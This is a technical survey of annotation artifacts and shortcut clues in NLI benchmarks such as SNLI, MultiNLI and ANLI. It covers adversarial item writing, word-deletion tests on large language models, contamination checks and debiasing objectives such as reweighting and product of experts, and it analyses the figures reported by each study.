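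In 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models on 148 items written to avoid the best-known clues, and the models scored between 93% and 98%. A hypothesis-only classifier still got 41.9% of these items right. The researchers kept only items for which every human label matched the intended one, so there is no independent human score to compare with the models' scores.

### Training on one corpus and testing on another

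A cheaper approach is to test a model on a corpus it wasn't trained on. Clues that come from one corpus's instructions or subject matter should then be less useful. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, did this with six models, of which BERT did best:

| BERT's training data | SNLI | MultiNLI | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
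| SNLI | 90.4% | 75.5% | 56.9% |
| MultiNLI | 80.4% | 84.0% | 55.0% |
| Both | 90.6% | | 59.1% |

The paper reports that BERT trained on SNLI scores 14.9 points lower on MultiNLI than on SNLI, while BERT trained on MultiNLI scores only 3.6 points lower on SNLI than on MultiNLI. It concludes that training on several genres helps. But MultiNLI is a harder test, so BERT would lose some of the 14.9 points whatever its training data.

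Comparing scores within a column keeps the test set the same. On MultiNLI, BERT scores 8.5 points lower when trained on SNLI than when trained on MultiNLI. On SNLI, it scores 10.0 points lower when trained on MultiNLI than when trained on SNLI. All six models lose more on SNLI than on MultiNLI when trained on the other dataset, so the results don't show that MultiNLI's variety of genres makes its models transfer better.

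These losses of 8.5 and 10 points can't all be due to clues, because the corpora also differ in vocabulary, sentence length and subject matter. A small loss wouldn't prove that a model ignores clues, because clues that work in both corpora, such as negation in contradictions, can raise its score on both. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis raise the possibility that the corpora have different artifacts, but they didn't test it.

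Scores on SICK are much worse. BERT trained on SNLI did no better than guessing, partly because SICK uses a narrower definition of contradiction. One SICK pair describes a child running over fallen leaves and a child lying on a road covered with dead leaves. Its label is neutral, but BERT predicted "contradiction", which would be right under SNLI's one-photo rule. SICK's labels aren't entirely consistent with the narrower definition, since taking off a cloak and putting one on count as a contradiction.

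Other errors have nothing to do with the definition. BERT labelled "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard" neutral, although they contradict each other under any reasonable rule. The negation is in the premise, and photo captions seldom mention what isn't there. The paper lists only a few errors for each model, too few to calculate how much of the loss comes from the different definition. A confusion matrix for SICK would help, because a narrower definition should produce N→C errors in particular.

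### Items written to defeat a model

*Adversarial NLI* (ANLI) takes a more direct approach. Nie and colleagues paid workers to find items that a strong model would get wrong, in three rounds:

1. A worker received a short passage as the premise and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit.
2. The model labelled the pair, and the worker saw its probabilities. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later rounds.
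3. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third decided if they disagreed.
4. The researchers made the development and test sets entirely from confirmed model errors. The training data also include hypotheses that the model had labelled correctly.
5. They trained a stronger model with the new data and began the next round.

The first round used BERT, and the other two used groups of RoBERTa models. Passages came from Wikipedia at first, and the third round added news, fiction and other genres. Workers found the later models harder to fool. The share of hypotheses that produced a confirmed error was 18% in the first round, 8% in the second and 9% in the third.

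The clues from SNLI and MultiNLI don't help on ANLI. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on those two corpora got 33.1%, 29.4% and 32.2% in the three rounds, which is no better than guessing. ANLI therefore meets the first requirement for measuring inflation, but its items were selected because models failed on them, even more directly than SNLI's hard items were. The full RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 25.4% and 22.1% in the second and third rounds, well below chance, which reflects how the items were chosen more than the model's ability.

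The model that workers write a test against can even change which of two models scores higher. After training that included the first round's data, RoBERTa scored 68.7% on the first round's test, which workers had written against BERT, while BERT scored 44.2%. On the second round's test, written against RoBERTa, BERT scored 32.6% and RoBERTa 19.3%.

ANLI also lets us test directly how much a model gains from training on items by the same writers it is tested on, because some writers' items appear only in the test set. Before training on any ANLI data, BERT scored almost the same on these writers' items as on the whole test (19.9% and 19.8%). After training on all three rounds, it scored 46.3% on their items and 50.5% on the whole test. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible, but BERT's grew with each round of training data, from 0.8 points to 1.4 and then 4.2. We would expect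 this if BERT was learning the habits of particular writers.

Training RoBERTa on ANLI alone and testing it on SNLI gives some idea of how much SNLI's own clues matter. When SNLI, MultiNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER were removed from the training data, RoBERTa's score on SNLI fell from 71.4% to 47.0% without premises, but only from 92.6% to 83.5% with them. The clues had lost most of their value, and some of the 9-point drop with premises must come from having much less training data and a different kind of premise. Clues specific to SNLI therefore probably added less than 9 points to RoBERTa's score. Clues common to SNLI and ANLI could have added more, but this comparison would not detect them.

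Low scores on ANLI have other causes besides missing clues. Its premises are longer, and 38% of the first-round items that Nie and colleagues analysed required reasoning about numbers or dates. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues, 2026) compares a small language model fine-tuned on ordinary text with another fine-tuned on lists of simple facts extracted from that text, such as that a child is outdoors. The list model scored 1.9 points lower than the text model on SNLI, where the text model scored about 91.6%, and between 9 and 14 points lower on ANLI. Fine details of wording evidently matter much more in ANLI.

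Scores on ANLI have risen since 2019, when RoBERTa scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% in the three rounds. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests from November 2026, OLMo 3 32B scored 74.0%, 61.1% and 56.8% without training on ANLI. GPT-4o averaged 71.4% over the three rounds, Qwen3.8-27B 75.2% and Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, 77.9%. The third round is still difficult for smaller models. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six models with about 4 to 30 billion parameters, and their best macro-F1 scores ranged from 50 to 67 when the prompt included worked examples.

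Grok scored 71.8% on MultiNLI and 6 points higher on ANLI. The researchers tested it on only 400 items from each round of ANLI and 400 from MultiNLI, but the difference is still about 2.4 standard errors. For a model like this, MultiNLI's disputed labels may lower the score by more than its clues raise it.

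## Whether large language models use the same clues

A fine-tuned encoder learns clues because they help it predict the labels it trains on. A large language model that gets only an instruction hasn't had that training, although its pre-training data may have included the benchmarks. A good score on unaltered test items could therefore come from inference, from clues or from memory of the test. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to separate these explanations by deleting whole classes of words, such as all the nouns, and measuring how much of their performance eight language models kept.

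### Deleting whole classes of words

Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *NLI Data Sanity Check*. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and then deleted every noun from the test items. Accuracy fell from 83.7% to 69.8%, which is still twice what guessing would get. BERT correctly labelled one pair whose premise had become "To be sure, not all are." and whose hypothesis had become "Every single is a." The researchers concluded that BERT must rely on clues, because nobody can draw inferences from such text.

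That seems too strong for this pair. "Not all" conflicts with "every single" as long as the missing nouns match, so a person comparing the two sentences might also choose contradiction. A model may also guess some of the missing words. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, tested this on news sentences. RoBERTa correctly guessed 34% of missing nouns when the rest of the sentence was intact and 15% when all the other nouns were missing too. A high score without nouns therefore shows that the model can often choose the right label from the remaining words, but not that it is using annotation artifacts.

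To compare models with different starting scores, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

R = 100 × (score on altered items − chance) / (score on intact items − chance)

Their fine-tuned RoBERTa-base scored 87.8% on intact MultiNLI items and 72.8% without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so the model kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, which gives an R of 72%. An R of 100% means no loss, and 0% means the model does no better than guessing.

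R is unstable when the starting score is close to chance. On ANLI's third round, a RoBERTa-large model scored 45.5%, only 12 points above chance, so each one-point change in accuracy on the altered items moves R by 8 points.

### More survives on MultiNLI than on ANLI

The researchers ran four open language models themselves (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3) and reached the other four through a hosting service. The table gives R, which for ANLI is the average over its three rounds. ANLI's writers had to find hypotheses that fooled a model.

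| Model | MultiNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MultiNLI, no verbs | ANLI, no verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72% | 24% | 81% | 66% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 79% | 49% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 76% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 71% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 64% | 58% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 66% | 56% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | 50% | 47% |
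| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43% | 38% | 60% | 68% |

Without nouns, the systems that answer directly kept 36–72% on MultiNLI and 14–29% on ANLI. Size made little difference on MultiNLI, where the two OLMo models kept nearly the same share. Grok, by contrast, kept almost as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. It is the only reasoning model in the study and answered only 400 items per task, so its result is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

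Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the contrast between the benchmarks to MultiNLI's clues. The clues are probably part of the reason, but nouns also carry more of the content in ANLI. By the 2021 study's counts, deleting the nouns removes about 4.7 words from each hypothesis in ANLI's first round, compared with 2.8 in MultiNLI, and about 24 words from each premise, compared with 6. Deleting verbs produces a much smaller contrast, which nearly disappears for Mistral. Deleting numbers removes 2–4% of the open models' above-chance performance on MultiNLI but 29–35% on ANLI, which fits ANLI's many questions about dates and quantities and has little to do with clues.

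Adverbs show the opposite pattern. Without them, the open models kept 73–77% on MultiNLI and 82–84% on ANLI. The software that sorted the words counts "not" and "never" as adverbs, and these are among MultiNLI's strongest clues to contradiction. But they also affect what a sentence means, so removing them would lower the accuracy of even a model that ignored clues.

### When damaged text pushes a model towards one answer

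Part of the loss comes from label-level bias. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives the same answer to 87% of the MultiNLI items without nouns. At most about 35% of the items have that gold label, so a model with this bias can score no more than about 48% (35 + 13), however well it uses the remaining words.

To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis recentred the answer scores. A language model gives each possible answer word a log-probability, and normally the highest one wins. Recentring first subtracts that answer's average over all the items with the same kind of damage. Here is an invented example:

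| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all items | −2.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| This item | −2.6 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| This item, recentred | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

The raw answer is neutral, but the model gives neutral a high score on nearly every item. For this item, neutral scores below its usual level and contradiction scores well above its usual level, so the recentred answer is contradiction.

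Recentring raised DeepSeek's R on MultiNLI without nouns from 22% to 49%. The model could still tell many items apart, but its general preference for one answer hid this. Recentring also reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy from 28.2 to 20.9 points. Mistral and Grok returned no answer scores, so the researchers used the models' raw answers, and Mistral's 36% is probably too low compared with the others.

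The method needs no gold labels, but it assumes the labels are about equally common. If 80% of the items were neutral, as might happen when a fact-checker retrieves a lot of irrelevant evidence, a high average score for neutral would be correct, and subtracting it would create errors. A preference for neutral may also be reasonable when half the content of a sentence is missing, although Talman and Chatzikyriakidis don't report which answer DeepSeek favoured.

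Smaller models can be just as lopsided on intact text. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested 12 open models on SNLI and MultiNLI with two worked examples in the prompt. The models generally leaned strongly towards entailment, and Llama 3.1 8B never answered "contradiction". However, the models had to answer with a digit (0 for neutral, 1 for entailment and 2 for contradiction), so they may have preferred the digit 1 rather than the entailment label. Swapping which digit stands for which label would show which they preferred.

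Bhatt and Ivanova's correction works like recentring, except that the averages come from 100 separate items with equal numbers of each label. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 49.0% to 54.4% on SNLI and from 49.2% to 59.1% on MultiNLI, so a preference for certain answers explained only part of its poor scores. Averages taken from a different prompt or a related model gave at least 80% of the usual improvement in only about one case in ten.

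Not all small models have such a strong preference. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026), Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 answered "T" to nearly all of 42,000 prompts about negation, while Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, two models of similar size, handled the task reliably.

### Looking for memorised test items

MultiNLI has been online since 2017, so language models may have seen its test items in training. If memorization explains why the models do well without nouns, removing the nouns should reduce their accuracy less on items they have seen than on the rest.

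Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could check this for OLMo because its developers publish their pre-training data. They searched an earlier version of that data for exact 13-word sequences from the test items. They found 21% of MultiNLI's premises and about 72% of the premises in ANLI's first two rounds, which come from Wikipedia. Long hypotheses from either benchmark rarely appeared (1–4%). Models therefore lost more on ANLI, the benchmark with more of its source text in the data.

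They also compared items whose premises they had found with the remaining items, for the four open models and five kinds of damage. The average difference across 80 comparisons was 0.8 points. Only seven differences were statistically significant, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four.

This is good evidence that familiarity with the premises doesn't help, but a model that had memorised an item would also know its hypothesis and label. The search found too few hypotheses to test that. An exact search also misses reformatted copies of a benchmark. A model could have learned MultiNLI's clues from a copy of the dataset's training set without memorising any test item.

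Indirect tests can overstate how much a model has memorized. When the researchers hid a word in each MultiNLI item, Qwen3.8-27B recovered it 56% of the time, but the word often appeared in the item's other sentence, so the model could have copied it. When they hid only words that appeared once in the item, the figure fell to 29%, slightly below the 34% for ANLI's first round.

### Easy and hard items without nouns

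If clues are the explanation, damaging the input should reduce accuracy less on items where a clue gives the right answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a simple hypothesis-only classifier to split MultiNLI into easy items, the 54.3% it got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. When they removed the nouns, OLMo 3 32B's accuracy fell 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones. The difference was 10.2 points when they shuffled the words and 18.1 when they removed the premise. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern less strongly.

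Without premises, OLMo 3 32B had an R of 39%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 55%. With only an instruction, it did about as well on the hypotheses as a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of them. Some of this performance may come from sound background knowledge, but the larger losses on hard items suggest that OLMo and the classifier rely on some of the same words.

The hosted models don't fit this account. Without nouns, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items. DeepSeek showed the expected difference only when the premise was missing, and Mistral and Grok never did. The smaller samples used for these models make a modest effect harder to detect, but they can't explain GPT-4o's clear result in the opposite direction. The researchers suggest that hosted models may use clues the simple classifier doesn't capture, such as word overlap, and accept that memorisation remains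 possible for these models.

### New items with and without the clues

The most direct test uses 368 items that no model could have seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built them as follows:

1. They took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and dropped any that shared a 13-word sequence with OLMo's data.
2. Two language models that were not among the eight, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, used these sentences as premises and wrote an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for each. For one set they followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples. For another, their instructions ruled out the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions.
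3. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended labels. The researchers kept only the items on which every label matched.

This left 168 items in MultiNLI's style, 148 items without its clues, and 52 pairs taken from successive versions of Wikipedia articles. The table gives R for the first two sets, once with nouns removed and once with only nouns and verbs kept. The second change also removes function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "not".

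| Model | No nouns, MultiNLI style | No nouns, clue-free | Nouns and verbs only, MultiNLI style | Nouns and verbs only, clue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73% | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54% | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |
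| Grok 4.7 | 50% | 42% | – | – |

When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the clue-free ones (37–57%). The items were new, so memory of the test can't explain this difference. Within the MultiNLI-style set, every model also lost less on easy items than on hard ones, by 11 to 28 points. This was true even of the hosted models, which showed little such effect on MultiNLI itself.

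The sets are small, so the difference between them has a standard error of roughly 8 points for a single model, and only Qwen and the two OLMo models show a clear gap. The agreement of all eight models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they answered the same items and an unusual batch would affect them all. The clue-free hypotheses are also longer, and most items had only one human label. The MultiNLI-style items may exaggerate the effect, since a hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI got 65.5% of them right, 11 points more than on MultiNLI itself.

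When only nouns and verbs remained, the ranking of the two sets reversed, and the models kept 42–59% on MultiNLI-style items and 62–74% on clue-free ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take this as a sign that MultiNLI's clues are in its function words. A simpler explanation for at least part of this result is that deleting words can change the correct answer. If the premise is "The shop will open" and the hypothesis is "The shop will not open", deleting "not" turns a contradiction into an entailment. A reader who correctly answers "entailment" is then marked wrong because the item is still labelled "contradiction".

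Negation appears in 39% of the contradictions in the MultiNLI-style set and in none of the clue-free ones. If a third of the 168 items are contradictions, about 22 contain a negation. A model that got all of those wrong would lose about 20 points of R, and the observed gaps are between 12 and 26 points. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about clues unless the shortened items are relabeled or those with negation are left out. The result without nouns doesn't have this problem.

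With intact text, the models scored 93–98% on the clue-free items and only slightly higher, 98–100%, on the MultiNLI-style ones. They can therefore make these inferences without the best-known clues, and the results above don't mean that they depend on clues when the text is intact. The experiments used one prompt per task, so the exact percentages could change with different wording.

### Answers from general knowledge

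A model can also do well on damaged items because it learned the answers in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested six models on the yes/no questions in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with supporting passages. On recent test sets, a classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the questions seem to have few usable clues. They also tested five of the six models on MultiNLI. Those five kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance on BioASQ without the passages, compared with 26–51% on MultiNLI without the premises. The most likely reason is the models' biomedical knowledge.

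The same can happen in NLI. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes an "attestation bias", a tendency to rely on whether the model has memorized the hypothesis from its training text. In one item, the premise "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails the hypothesis "Geysers are found in New Zealand". The reverse is not an entailment, but a model that has memorized facts about New Zealand's geysers may still label it as one. Removing give-away words such as "nobody" from a dataset would not fix this error.

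### Clues in text that language models write

Researchers increasingly use language models to write NLI items, and these items can contain stronger clues than those written by people. Proebsting and Poliak had GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions, using the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. When trained on the hypotheses alone, without the captions, BERT classified between 86% and 96% of the model-written ones correctly, compared with 72% of the human-written ones.

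The main reason is repetition. "Swimming" appears in about 16,300 of GPT-4's hypotheses, and 92% of those are contradictions. They make up about a third of all GPT-4's contradictions, whereas "sleeping" appears in about 3% of the human-written ones. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times. It is a sensible false caption for most photos, and GPT-4 wrote each set of captions without access to its earlier ones, so it couldn't detect the repetition. A Naive Bayes classifier using only the ten most informative words got over 60% accuracy on each model's hypotheses but barely beat guessing on SNLI.

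Some clues seem to come from the prompt, which included the example with the two dogs. The example's true caption begins with "There", and 99% of the 16,707 Mistral hypotheses containing that word are entailments. Its neutral caption contains "catch", and 95% of the Llama hypotheses containing that word are neutral. Proebsting and Poliak also trace Llama's "Someone" to the prompt, but the word in the prompt is "Some". SNLI's workers saw the same example, yet "There" isn't among the strongest clues in the hypotheses they wrote.

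The clues in hypotheses written by language models also resemble those in human-written ones. A BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses labelled 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses correctly, well above its score on SNLI's own. A new test set written by a language model may therefore favour models that learned SNLI's clues, even if all its sentences are new.

However, clues in training text don't always make the trained model worse. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write items like MultiNLI's. Hypotheses made up entirely of words from the premise were more than twice as common in the generated items as in MultiNLI, but a similar share of them were entailments, about 92% compared with 90%.

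They then trained another copy of Llama 2 on the new items and tested it on HANS, where high word overlap is often misleading. This training didn't consistently lower its scores, though training on real MultiNLI data usually raised them more or lowered them less. When they selected training items so that overlap always meant entailment, accuracy on the HANS items with misleading overlap dropped towards zero. The harm seems to depend on how strong the clue is, but they tested only one small model and one type of clue.

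### Several clues at once

Most tests plant one misleading clue in each item. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) combined several that point the same way. They first looked for features that still affect GPT-5.1, using sets of MultiNLI items with equal numbers of each label. When the sentences shared most of their words, GPT-5.1 answered "entailment" 43% of the time and "neutral" 21%. When the sentences had little similarity in meaning, it answered "neutral" 44% of the time. Older encoders leaned the same way. Wrong labels may add to the first effect, because neutral items with high overlap are rare and some are probably mislabelled.

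They then wrote 6,000 items, each with five features that favour entailment:

- a hypothesis much shorter than the premise
- high word overlap
- high similarity in meaning
- a word such as "might"
- "he" for a person whose job is mostly done by men

A second set had three of the five features in each item. The table gives accuracy, where guessing would get 33%.

| Model | Three features | Three, with reasoning | Five features | Five, with reasoning |
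|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 68.6% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that combined biases still mislead the strongest models and that reasoning helps little. The low scores with five features depend heavily on how the neutral items are labelled. In these items, the premise describes someone with a unisex name, such as a constable called Alex, and the hypothesis says what "he" might do. The label is neutral because Alex could be a woman. But under the conventions of SNLI and MultiNLI, both sentences describe the same situation, so "he" would normally mean Alex and the answer would be entailment.

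A third of the items are neutral. If GPT-5.1 with reasoning got all of them wrong, its 57.1% accuracy would mean that it got about 86% of the others right. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figure would be 95%. The fall in accuracy from three features to five is also hard to interpret, because every item in the five-feature set has the "he" feature but only some in the three-feature set do. The disputed labels don't explain all the errors, since the models also made more errors on contradictions than on entailments, which is better evidence of a bias towards entailment.

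Features that favour different labels may partly cancel out. Sun and colleagues selected SNLI items with high similarity in meaning, which favours entailment, and low word overlap, which favours neutral. Gemma 3 27B got 74.3% of these right, compared with 73.6% of items with only high similarity and 71.5% of items with only low overlap. The difference between the first two figures is small enough to be chance.

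## Reducing the bias and checking that it worked

Debiasing methods change either a model's training data or its training objective. Researchers developed the best-known ones around 2019 and 2020 for models that learn lexical clues from labelled pairs. A language model that answers from a prompt has no such training step, so these methods don't apply to it directly.

### Changing the training data

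One option is to filter the data, removing items until a clue no longer predicts the label. Removing every item that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right goes too far, because a word like "no" would then become evidence against contradiction. Of 100 SNLI hypotheses that contain "no", about 84 are contradictions. Removing 76 of those would leave 8 contradictions among 24 items, the one third expected if the word were uninformative. But that discards three quarters of the items with the word, and many other words need balancing too.

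Adding items avoids this loss. In 2020, Zhou and Bansal tried it on MultiNLI with a sentence encoder. Their test items contained words such as "not", "never" and "anything", and half were contradictions. The model got only 45.7% of the non-contradictions right. They then added copies of training items in which these words occurred without a contradiction. Accuracy on the non-contradictions rose to 46.3% with 500 extra items, 49.0% with 20,000 and 47.9% with 50,000, so balancing didn't fully remove the bias.

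They also tried adding artificial items with clauses like "and false is not true". Just 500 of these raised accuracy on non-contradictions with similar clauses from 38.7% to 65.8%, but left accuracy on the natural sentences at 45.7%. The model had evidently learned to ignore the clauses without learning much about negation.

Changing the model worked better. Zhou and Bansal added a bag-of-words sub-model. During training, they removed the part of the combined output that could be predicted from the sub-model's output, so the main model had to use other information. They switched the sub-model off at test time. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.3% on the non-contradictions but fell from 69.8% to 68.4% on MultiNLI.

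Their totals also imply a drop in accuracy on contradictions, which the paper doesn't discuss. Accuracy on the whole test set of contradiction words rose from 70.5% to 72.6%, but since half the items are contradictions, accuracy on those must have fallen from about 95% to 89%. The share of missed contradictions therefore more than doubled, which matters to anyone hoping to reduce C→N errors.

Swapping the two sentences is another way to add data. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, doubled MultiNLI's training set this way, so that the workers' wording appeared in the premise half the time. Contradictions kept their label, and a RoBERTa model relabelled the rest. BERT-base's accuracy on SNLI's hard items barely changed, from 72.2% to 71.7%. People judged only 84% of a sample of the new labels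 correct, and the labelling errors may have cancelled out some of the benefit.

### Editing the premise to change the label

A more targeted way to balance a clue is to keep the hypothesis and edit the premise until the label changes. Srikanth and Rudinger did this by hand to test a model. In December 2025, Román Jaimes used language models to do it for training:

1. He sampled 14,631 SNLI training items containing the word pairs with the highest LF-LMI scores, such as "nobody is".
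2. GPT-5 mini changed as few words of each premise as possible so that the same hypothesis needed a different label.
3. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each result, and he kept only those that both approved.
4. He took an ELECTRA-small already trained on SNLI and trained it further on the original items, their 14,631 edited versions and 29,262 random SNLI items, drawn afresh for each of three epochs.

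In one edited item, the hypothesis is "The boys are outside" and the new premise has two boys jumping on a trampoline inside.

The test used 468 development items and their edited versions. The share of pairs with both answers right rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on SNLI's ordinary development set fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. Without the random SNLI items, the gain on the pairs was the same, but accuracy on the ordinary set fell to 84.1%.

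The original model seemed to neglect the premise on these pairs. It got 81.6% of the single items right, which implies that it got both items wrong in only 0.3% of pairs. If its errors on the two items had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 3%. A model that often keeps its answer when the premise changes would produce this pattern, because the same answer can't be right for both items.

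The improvement is harder to interpret because no edited item is neutral. The edits turned entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral items into one or the other. Neutral items made up a quarter of the new training set instead of a third, and only a sixth when the random items were left out. The model may have learned to answer "neutral" less often, which would reduce C→N errors even if it used the premise no better than before. This could also explain some of the drop to 84.1%, which Román Jaimes attributes to forgetting. A confusion matrix would show whether the model answered "neutral" less often.

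The labels are also stricter than SNLI's, because the checking instructions treated anything the premise doesn't mention as absent from the scene. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" would therefore contradict a premise about two running dogs that doesn't mention a stick. Training on such labels could produce more false contradictions in fact-checking. Since the same procedure produced the training and test items, the model may also have learned patterns in GPT-5 mini's wording. Premises edited by people would make a fairer test.

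### Two objectives that are easy to confuse

Reweighting and product of experts both use a biased model, often a hypothesis-only classifier, to change how a main model learns. Let *b* and *p* be the probabilities that the biased model and the main model assign to the three labels. Ordinary training minimises −log *p*(right label).

Reweighting multiplies each item's loss by a weight. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used one minus the biased model's probability for the right label:

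loss = −(1 − b(right label)) × log p(right label)

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, squared this weight, which further reduces the influence of easy items.

Product of experts, which both papers also tested, combines the two models' answers before calculating the loss:

q = softmax(log p + log b)

loss = −log q(right label)

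Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, hence the name. The loss from *q* trains only the main model, which is then used alone at test time.

Suppose the biased model gives the right label a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, while the main model gives each label one third. The combined probability of the right label is then 0.9. The slope of the loss with respect to the main model's score for that label has size 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, compared with 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 in ordinary training. The main model therefore learns little from this item, because the biased model already predicts the right label well.

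The table also includes a case where the clue is misleading, so the biased model gives a probability of 0.9 to a wrong label and 0.05 to the right one.

| Training method | Push when the clue is right | Push when the clue is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Product of experts | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Reweighting by 1 − b(right label) | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Reweighting by 1 − 0.5 × highest probability in b | 0.37 | 0.37 |

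The first two debiasing methods diverge as the main model learns, though they look similar here. Suppose the main model now gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on the item with the misleading clue. Ordinary training and reweighting by 1 − b(right label) both give a push of about 0.1 toward that label. In the product, the two models' predictions nearly cancel out, so the right label gets only 0.49 and the push is still 0.51. Product of experts therefore trains the main model to outweigh the clue, while reweighting only changes how much each item counts.

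### When each objective fails

Clark and colleagues show that product of experts is justified if the clue and the rest of the item are independent once the label is known. In that case,

p(label given everything) ∝ p(label given the rest) × p(label given the clue) / p(label)

When the labels are equally common, the division makes no difference. The biased model supplies the second factor, so the main model has to learn only the first.

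To test less favourable conditions, they added a digit to the start of each MultiNLI hypothesis as an artificial clue to the label. In one version, the digit matched the label 80% of the time. In another, it matched only 3% of the time, so it effectively ruled out one label. In a third, a second digit at the end showed whether the first was reliable, but the biased model didn't receive this second digit. The table gives accuracy on test items with random digits at the start.

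| Training method | Digit suggests a label | Digit rules out a label | Reliability varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Product with a learned weight | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Ordinary, with random digits in training | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Reweighting did little when the digit ruled out a label, because the biased model gave the right label a probability of about 50% on almost every item, so almost every item got the same weight. Product of experts overcorrected when the first digit's reliability varied. Where the last digit marked the first as unreliable, the main model gave the label suggested by the first digit an average probability of only 22.5%, when a third would have been neutral. It had learned to cancel out the biased model and kept doing so at test time, without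 the biased model. Letting the main model learn how much weight to give the biased model on each item, as in the fourth row, mostly fixed this.

### Gains on hard items overstate the benefit

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested both objectives on SNLI with BERT and with InferSent, an older sentence encoder. They report accuracy on the whole test set and on the hard items. The easy scores below are calculated from those figures, given that 67% of the items are easy. The last column gives the estimated accuracy if only a third of the items were easy, which is the share expected if the clues were uninformative.

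| Model and training | All | Hard | Easy | A third easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 90.5% | 80.5% | 95.5% | 85.5% |
| BERT, reweighting | 89.6% | 83.0% | 92.8% | 86.3% |
| BERT, product of experts | 90.1% | 82.2% | 94.0% | 86.1% |
| InferSent, ordinary | 84.2% | 68.9% | 91.8% | 76.5% |
| InferSent, reweighting | 73.5% | 73.1% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| InferSent, product of experts | 80.4% | 73.7% | 83.6% | 77.0% |

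Reweighting raised BERT's score on hard items by 2.5 points but raised the estimate in the last column by only 0.8. Many clues in the hard items point to a wrong label, so a model that tends to predict against the clues does better on those items and worse on the easy ones. Reweighting nearly closed the gap between InferSent's easy and hard scores, mainly by lowering the easy score by 18 points. The hard score rose by 4 points, so reporting it alone would have hidden that loss.

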